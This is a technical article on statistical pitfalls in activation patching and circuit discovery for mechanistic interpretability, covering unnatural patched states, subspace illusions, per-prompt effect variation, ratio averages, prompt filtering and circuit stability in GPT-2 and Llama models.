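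Li and Janson also searched for circuits of 1,000 connections on IOI. With optimal ablation outside the circuit, the loss was 32% lower than with paired prompts, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with random prompts. The gains over averages and random prompts are expected, because no replacement that ignores the prompt can beat the best constant. The gain over paired prompts is more informative, because paired prompts can leak useful information and still did worse.

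In a third experiment, they replaced the subject of a factual prompt with an optimised constant instead of noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL at the last position then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% after noise. In the layers around 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. They had trained the constant to maximise recovery, which favours high peaks. The low values in the other layers are therefore better evidence that the method locates information more sharply.

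A commenter on another forum post, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, warned that anyone who searches for a circuit by setting many components to zero or to their averages can get almost any result with a small circuit, because the search can ablate important components whose errors happen to cancel. The commenter suggested ablating components at random instead, which makes it harder for the search to rely on one convenient combination.

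### A state that no prompt produces

All of these comparisons leave open whether the later layers' response to a patched state tells us anything about their normal work. Compare the toy network with a second network that adds its routes:

| Bypass and mediator | Y = 2d + 3m + 4dm | Y = 2d + 7m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (input x0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 (patched) | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 (patched) | 3 | 7 |
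| 1 and 1 (input x1) | 9 | 9 |

Both networks give the same output on every input they can receive, so training on those inputs would not favour one over the other. Patching correctly measures a pure indirect effect of 3 in the first network and 7 in the second, and an interaction of 4 in the first and 0 in the second. A language model receives far more than two inputs, and combinations similar to those created by patching may occur on other prompts, which leaves less room for arbitrary responses.

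The missing combinations violate positivity, so an analyst of patient data would have to extrapolate, perhaps by assuming that the effect of aspirin is linear. In a network, the patched run gives the actual output for these combinations, but that output depends on how the later layers extrapolate. Training shaped their response to the combinations that text produces, but may not have constrained their response to others.

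*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching single coordinates will almost always create such states if one tries enough pairs. Suppose a component's natural activations fill a circle of radius r around zero, including the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre.

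They prove that patching is guaranteed to stay within the natural set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. This is the positivity condition, applied to activations. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes satisfy it.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move activations from natural ones. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, and another replaces the activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses optimisation to find directions that behave like a chosen variable when patched. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further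 from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They didn't measure patches of whole attention heads, so the evidence for those is less direct.

### When the departure does harm

An unnatural state isn't always a problem. If the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues consider a change that later layers ignore harmless for claims about the output. Such a change can still mislead someone making claims about what happens inside those layers.

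A departure does harm when it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit is active only if h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 is above zero, which never happens on ordinary inputs. To turn class B into class A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 0), then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The answer changes to A as intended, but only through a unit that the network doesn't use to recognise real members of class A.

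The damage may also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same patched activation gives the expected answer as long as a signal from elsewhere is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the network chooses a third class, which it would not do for an ordinary input.

### Patching a direction

Patching along a direction instead of replacing a whole component makes this kind of problem easier to produce. If v is a vector of length 1, and the activation's coordinate along it is p in the current run and p′ in the other run, then

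patched activation = h + (p′ − p)v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can create a mediator. In their toy network, the input x produces three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The output ignores h1, and h2 is always zero, so patching either alone does not change the output.

Now take the direction halfway between them, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along it from an input x′ gives

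((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x),

and the output becomes (x′ − x) + x = x′. The patch works perfectly, although it leaves h3, which normally carries the signal, untouched. The variation in h1 has moved h2 away from zero for the first time.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction in the layer 8 MLP that carries information to the name movers about which of the two names comes first. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. The table shows how much each patch at the last position lowers the preference for the right name. A drop of more than 100% means that the patch reverses the preference on average.

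| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that doesn't | 0% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the residual direction that remains after the same kind of test | 127.5% |

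Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model, but patching one direction inside it closes nearly half the gap between the two names. Most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output is removed. The direction that DAS finds in the residual stream keeps most of its effect under the same test, so DAS doesn't always find misleading directions.

Makelov and colleagues also offer an explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that the best places to edit a fact needn't be those with the largest causal effects. Changing a weight matrix along one direction is approximately equivalent to patching along one direction, so an edit can work by activating a normally inactive pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

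Whether "illusion" is the right word depends on what counts as a part of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in their toy network is artificial. If the axes are rotated so that v is one of them, the coordinate along v is x/√2. It enters the output with weight √2 and so contributes x, while the contributions of the other coordinates add up to zero. In these coordinates, v carries the signal and the misleading pair of directions lies elsewhere.

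The natural activation for x′ is (x′, 0, x′), and the patched activation also differs from it only by a change that does not affect the output. By Grant and colleagues' criterion, the patched activation is harmless to a claim about the output and misleading only about which hidden values carry the signal. Patching h3 alone gives (x, 0, x′), which no input produces either.

This defence is weaker for GPT-2, because a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, and the architecture keeps the two apart. Makelov and colleagues also expect to find such directions in every MLP that lies between two communicating components. It seems unlikely that all of these MLPs contain routes for the same signal that happen to cancel. Patching the whole component as well is an easy check. If patching the direction has an effect but patching the whole component doesn't, the direction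 is suspect.

### Staying closer to natural states

Grant and colleagues reduced the departure by adding a penalty to the DAS search. The penalty is based on the distance between a patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful.

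On an artificial task with ten classes, searching with the penalty alone lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and both versions succeeded more than 99% of the time. The directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of the search.

Grant and colleagues point out that a silent route may open even when the distance is smaller, and they have no general test for which departures do harm. The target is also an average, which may not itself be a natural activation. The method can only help a search for directions. Someone who patches a whole head has no direction to adjust and can only choose a different prompt.

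### Which effects are exposed

The activation inserted to compute a natural effect is one that the network produced on some prompt, so the activation itself isn't unnatural. Combining it with the rest of the run can still put the network in an unnatural state.

| Procedure | Does some prompt produce the inserted activation? | Does some prompt produce the combined state? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a full layer at all positions | Yes | Yes |
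| Patch a head from a paired prompt | Yes | Usually not |
| Patch a head from a random prompt | Yes | Usually not, and the conflict is often larger |
| Restore a head after adding noise to the input | Yes | No |
| Patch one direction within a component | Its coordinate, but usually not the whole activation | Usually not |
| Use zero, an average or an optimal constant | Usually not | Usually not |

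Only fixed-value ablation therefore depends on where zero happens to lie, or on how later layers respond to an average that no prompt produces. Natural effects of single heads still depend on mixed runs. Each pure or total direct or indirect effect compares one mixed run with one ordinary run. The interaction depends on mixed runs the most because it uses both, while the overall total effect uses only ordinary runs.

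Paired prompts that share most of their words limit the conflict between a head and its bypass, and Li and Janson regard this as the main reason such prompts are popular. But interactions are also less likely to appear when the prompts are very similar. Grant and colleagues suggest reporting any departure that affects later layers and repeating the patch in different contexts. If a head's effect persists across several natural baselines, it is less likely to depend on one unusual combination.

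## Whether an average over prompts describes any prompt

The published effects of individual heads are mostly averages over hundreds or thousands of pairs of prompts. Such an average measures how much a patch changes the output over the whole set, but it may not resemble the effect on any single prompt. Unlike medical researchers, who usually have to settle for averages, researchers who study networks can measure the effect on each prompt.

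### Both outcomes for the same prompt

Nobody can observe the same unit under two treatments, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. A trial compares groups instead, and this reveals only an average effect. Suppose half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. That result is consistent with a drug that has no effect on anyone, and also with one that cures everyone who would have stayed ill and keeps everyone else from recovering.

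Networks don't have this problem, as Vig and colleagues noted. An experimenter who patches a head in 1,000 pairs of prompts gets 1,000 separate effects, and can then count the negative ones or find the prompts with the largest without running the network again.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a head always raises the logit of the name that comes first in the sentence. This adds 2 to the logit difference in the half of the prompts where that name is right and subtracts 2 in the half where it is wrong. The average effect is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing.

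Averaging over more prompts doesn't make the mean describe any of them. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is accurate and runs from about −0.12 to +0.12, but no prompt has an effect in that range. Splitting the prompts by the order of the names would show what the head does.

| Effect across prompts | Mean | Standard deviation | Average size, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
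| 0 on every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 on half, −2 on half | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 on every prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +10 on a tenth, 0 on the rest | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last row shows that a large spread doesn't require opposite signs. The head in that row never does harm, but it matters on only a few prompts.

In the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across pairs was larger than the absolute value of the mean effect for 22 of the 26 heads. Their confidence intervals for the means are narrow only because they used 1,000 pairs. Multiplying half the width of an interval by √1000/1.96, or about 16, recovers the standard deviation. By this calculation, the four exceptions are name movers 9.9 and 9.6 and the two negative name movers. The table shows results for five heads.

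| Head | Pure indirect effect, mean | Standard deviation | Total indirect effect, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | +2.575 ± 0.073 | 1.18 | +0.294 ± 0.037 | 0.60 |
| 10.0 | +0.821 ± 0.065 | 1.05 | +0.378 ± 0.037 | 0.60 |
| 8.6 | −0.021 ± 0.020 | 0.32 | +1.214 ± 0.060 | 0.97 |
| 5.5 | +0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.26 | +1.082 ± 0.034 | 0.55 |
| 3.0 | 0.000 ± 0.009 | 0.15 | +0.544 ± 0.018 | 0.29 |

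If the effects of head 10.0 followed a bell curve, restoring it would lower the logit difference on about one pair in five. Under the same assumption, removing head 9.9 would improve the model's answer on about three pairs in ten, although it makes the answer worse on average. The means and intervals don't show whether the effects follow a bell curve.

The count of 22 also overstates how erratic the heads are. Eleven of those heads have a mean pure effect between -0.1 and 0.1, and almost any spread is large compared with a mean near zero. For head 3.0, the standard deviation of 0.15 is small compared with the model's usual logit difference of about 3.5, so its average of zero doesn't come from large effects that cancel. For the total indirect effect, the standard deviation exceeds the mean in only about 15 of the 26 heads.

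Some of the spread comes from the baselines and not from the prompts under study, because each pair has its own set of unrelated names. Running every prompt against several baselines would separate the two:

variance of the effect = variance between prompts of each prompt's average effect + average variance between baselines for the same prompt.

If the second part were large, even the effect on a single prompt would be an average that depends on which baselines the experimenter chose.

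### Averages of ratios

When an effect is a ratio, there is more than one way to average it. Vig and colleagues divide by the baseline output separately for each prompt before they average. Suppose that on one prompt, changing a word raises the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.1 to 10, and on another from 2 to 4. Three reasonable summaries of these four numbers are:

- the average of the proportional effects: (99 + 1)/2 = 50
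- the proportional effect on the average ratio: 7/1.05 − 1 = 5.7
- the proportional effect that corresponds to the average logarithm: √(100 × 2) − 1 = 13.1

The first summary is large because of the prompt with the small baseline. A proportional effect can't fall below −1 but has no upper limit, so a few prompts on which "he" was very unlikely can dominate the average.

The average of proportional effects can also be positive for both words at once. If the ratio of "he" to "she" quadruples on one prompt and falls to a quarter on another, the effects are +3 and −0.75, which average +1.125. The ratio of "she" to "he" has the same average effect. The average change in the log ratio is zero whichever word comes first, which is another reason to prefer the logit difference.

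Any average also depends on the mix of prompts. GPT-2 small's average total effect of 112 on the profession prompts combines 129 for stereotypically female professions with 15 for stereotypically male ones, so the female group must have more than four fifths of the weight. With equal weights, the average would be 72. GPT-2 medium averages 121 and 95 for the two groups, so equal weights would lower its overall average only from 116 to 108. The two models look almost equally biased under the original mix, but GPT-2 medium would look considerably more biased if the groups had equal weight.

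Vig and colleagues repeated their main analyses with three other measures and found the same broad patterns but different effect sizes. On Winobias, the total effect in the largest GPT-2 model is about nine times that in the smallest by the original measure. It is only 1.3 times as large by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the two candidates' probabilities.

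### Dividing by a total effect near zero

The proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Suppose a head has the same indirect effect on four prompts, but the total effect varies.

| Prompt | Indirect effect | Total effect | Proportion mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 300% |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −300% |

The four proportions average 10%, while the average indirect effect divided by the average total effect is 0.3/1, or 30%. If the total effect on the fourth prompt were 0.05 instead of −0.1, the average proportion would rise from 10% to 235%, but the ratio of the averages would fall only from 30% to 29%.

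A change of input can have effects inside the network that nearly cancel, leaving a total effect near zero. On the third prompt, the head adds 0.3 and the rest of the network subtracts 0.2. The ratio of averages is less affected by such prompts, but it also becomes unstable if the total effects cancel across the data set. Reporting the indirect and total effects separately avoids this problem.

### Leaving out the awkward prompts

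Another solution is to discard prompts with small or negative total effects. Vig and colleagues did this in their main Winobias analyses, keeping 87 of 160 prompts for GPT-2 small. They also published the total effects without the filter.

| Model | Total effect, filtered prompts | Total effect, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 0.118 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.249 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.774 | 0.474 |
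| GPT-2 large | 0.751 | 0.427 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1.049 | 0.660 |

For GPT-2 small, these figures imply that the 73 discarded prompts had an average total effect of about −0.04. The filter also changes the comparison between models. The largest model's total effect is about nine times the smallest's on the prompts the filter keeps, but 55 times on all prompts.

Keeping only positive effects makes the average positive even if there is no real tendency. If total effects followed a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the positive half would average 0.8. This may be why the copy of GPT-2 small with random weights still had a total effect of 0.07 on Winobias.

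Filtering is reasonable for someone who wants to know which heads mediate the bias when the model shows it. The results then apply only to the prompts that pass the filter, and different models may be tested on different prompts because the filter uses each model's own total effects. Winobias comes with official statistics on how many men and women work in each occupation. Choosing prompts by those statistics would keep the same set for every model.

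### How much a circuit changes with the data

Variation between prompts matters more when researchers use average effects to choose a circuit's components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much circuits change when the data or the method changes. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than.

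Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact effect of noising individual connections in GPT-2 small, without gradient estimates. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With the basic gradient method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. They describe the extra variation as noise, but the gradient estimate's error is deterministic for a given pair of prompts and varies only between pairs.

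They then tested whole circuits with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. It creates a new data set of the same size by drawing prompts at random from the original one, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They compared every two circuits by the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them.

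The average index over all models and tasks was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. The table gives each model's average index, then its circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the whole model's.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | not reported | 0.42, error 21% | 0.33, error 21% |
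| IOI | 0.67, error 11% | 0.39, error 66% | 0.34, error 69% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00, error 8% | 0.66, error 80% | 0.69, error 75% |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small seems to come from a circuit with only one connection. On IOI and agreement, the Llama circuits do not match the model on most prompts, so they describe it badly whether or not they are stable. These results are stronger evidence that this search method is unreliable on Llama than they are of anything about Llama's mechanisms.

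A circuit can also change without a large change in the effects. Suppose a search keeps every connection with an average effect above 0.50. A connection whose true average is 0.51, with a standard error of 0.05, will be in the circuit in only 58% of resampled data sets. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index counts all connections equally and might miss a stable core.

There are signs of such a core in GPT-2 small. When several choices were varied at once on Greater-Than, only 464 of 32,491 possible connections appeared in any circuit. About half of those appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and the connection from the second-to-last MLP to the logits appeared in more than 90%.

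Méloux and colleagues found that circuits overlapped more when they generated new data sets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799) than when they used bootstrap resampling. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than the choice of particular connections is to resampling. But the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing fresh data, so it should give roughly the same overlap as newly generated prompts. The original and generated data sets probably differ in other ways. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit error also fell from 66% to 15% with the generated data.

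Even on the same data, the result depended on the version of the search. For the instruction-trained Llama on Greater-Than, one version returned 10 connections and another returned 28, with only 3 in common. Their errors were 20% and 19%, which gives little reason to choose one over the other.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also advise testing other search settings and varying the corrupted prompt or the strength of the noise. They tentatively propose a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Only the one-connection circuit meets this threshold in their own bootstrap results, so the index needs to be read together with the circuit's size and error.

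### Testing a circuit prompt by prompt

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests, each using the results on individual prompts.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The circuit passes unless the data show that its probability of scoring higher than the model differs from ½ by more than a chosen tolerance. This detects a circuit that matches the model's average only because a few high scores make up for many low ones. But the test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 2 above the model on half of the prompts and 2 below it on the rest passes, while one that scores 0.001 below it on every prompt fails.

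For the independence test, Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and compare the remaining network with the full model. If the circuit did all the computation relevant to the task, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it. Any association suggests that some relevant information lies outside the circuit, even if the remaining network does badly on average.

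The minimality test is meant to find unnecessary connections. It measures how much the score changes when one connection is removed and averages the absolute change, so effects of +2 and −2 average to 2 rather than 0. To estimate how large this change would be for a connection that doesn't matter, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and measure the change. They repeat this many times to get a distribution for comparison, and correct for testing many connections.

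| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit can fail these strict tests and still be useful. Shi and colleagues also compare circuits with random subnetworks and conclude that the circuits found in trained models are far from random. Removing 20% of the connections from two of these circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

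A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data don't contradict the ideal, which is more likely with few prompts, so passing is weaker evidence than it may seem. Unlike a pass or a fail, the distribution of Δ would show how often the circuit differs from the model and by how much.

### When each text appears only once

Studies with paired prompts compare a sentence with an edited version of itself, so the topic usually stays the same. Natural text doesn't come in pairs, so when a researcher records activations on thousands of separate questions and compares the toxic answers with the harmless ones, each question appears under only one condition, like each patient in an observational study.

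Suppose a data set has 100 questions about politics, 80 of them hostile in tone, and 100 about cooking, 20 of them hostile. The model gives toxic answers to 10% of political questions and 2% of cooking questions, whatever their tone. Hostile questions then get toxic answers 8.4% of the time and neutral ones 3.6%, although tone has no effect. Any neuron that responds to tone would appear to be involved in toxicity.

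Weighting can remove this difference. Each question gets the weight

weight = share of all questions with this tone / share of questions on this topic with this tone.

A hostile political question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a hostile cooking question gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 80 hostile political questions then count as 50, and so do the 20 hostile cooking questions. Weighting balances the neutral questions in the same way, so both tones have a weighted toxicity rate of 6% and the false effect disappears.

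Fotouhi and colleagues extend this idea to questions and activations that are lists of numbers. They took their questions from the public collection RealToxicityPrompts and had GPT-4 label the answers as toxic or not. Simple shares don't exist for lists of numbers, and estimated ones can produce enormous weights, so they used entropy balancing to find weights that are as even as possible while removing the correlation between question and topic. To estimate an MLP's indirect effect, they compared each question that had a toxic answer with 200 other questions from the data, and limited the influence of the highest and lowest 5% of values.

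Fotouhi and colleagues found that responsibility was spread more widely among MLPs after this adjustment, but this doesn't show that patching studies have the same problem, because the comparison was with their own method without the topic adjustment, not with activation patching. The topics also differed only modestly in toxicity, from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% in Phi-3-mini. Fotouhi and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and leave for future work whether disabling the MLPs they identified makes the answers less toxic.

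Weighting can balance only the topics the researcher has defined, and the three broad topics in this study leave plenty of variation within each. It would be simpler for someone who can run the model to write a harmless question on the same topic as each toxic one and patch between the two. Reporting the effects separately for each topic would then show whether a component plays the same role in all of them.

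### What to report with an effect

A useful description of an effect starts with where the prompts came from, which ones the researcher left out, and how each baseline relates to its prompt. It also includes the output scale and, if the effect is a ratio, whether the researcher divided before or after averaging.

The confidence interval for the mean should account for prompts that share a template. If a head's average effect varied between the 15 IOI templates with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean as an estimate for sentences in general would have a standard error of at least 0.5/√15, or about 0.13, however many names the researcher tried. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts includes this variation in the interval.

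Readers also need the distribution of the effects. A histogram or a few percentiles and the share of negative effects would be enough. For head 9.9, the 95% interval for the mean pure indirect effect runs from 2.50 to 2.65, but if the effects were normally distributed, 95% of individual pairs would fall between about 0.3 and 4.9.
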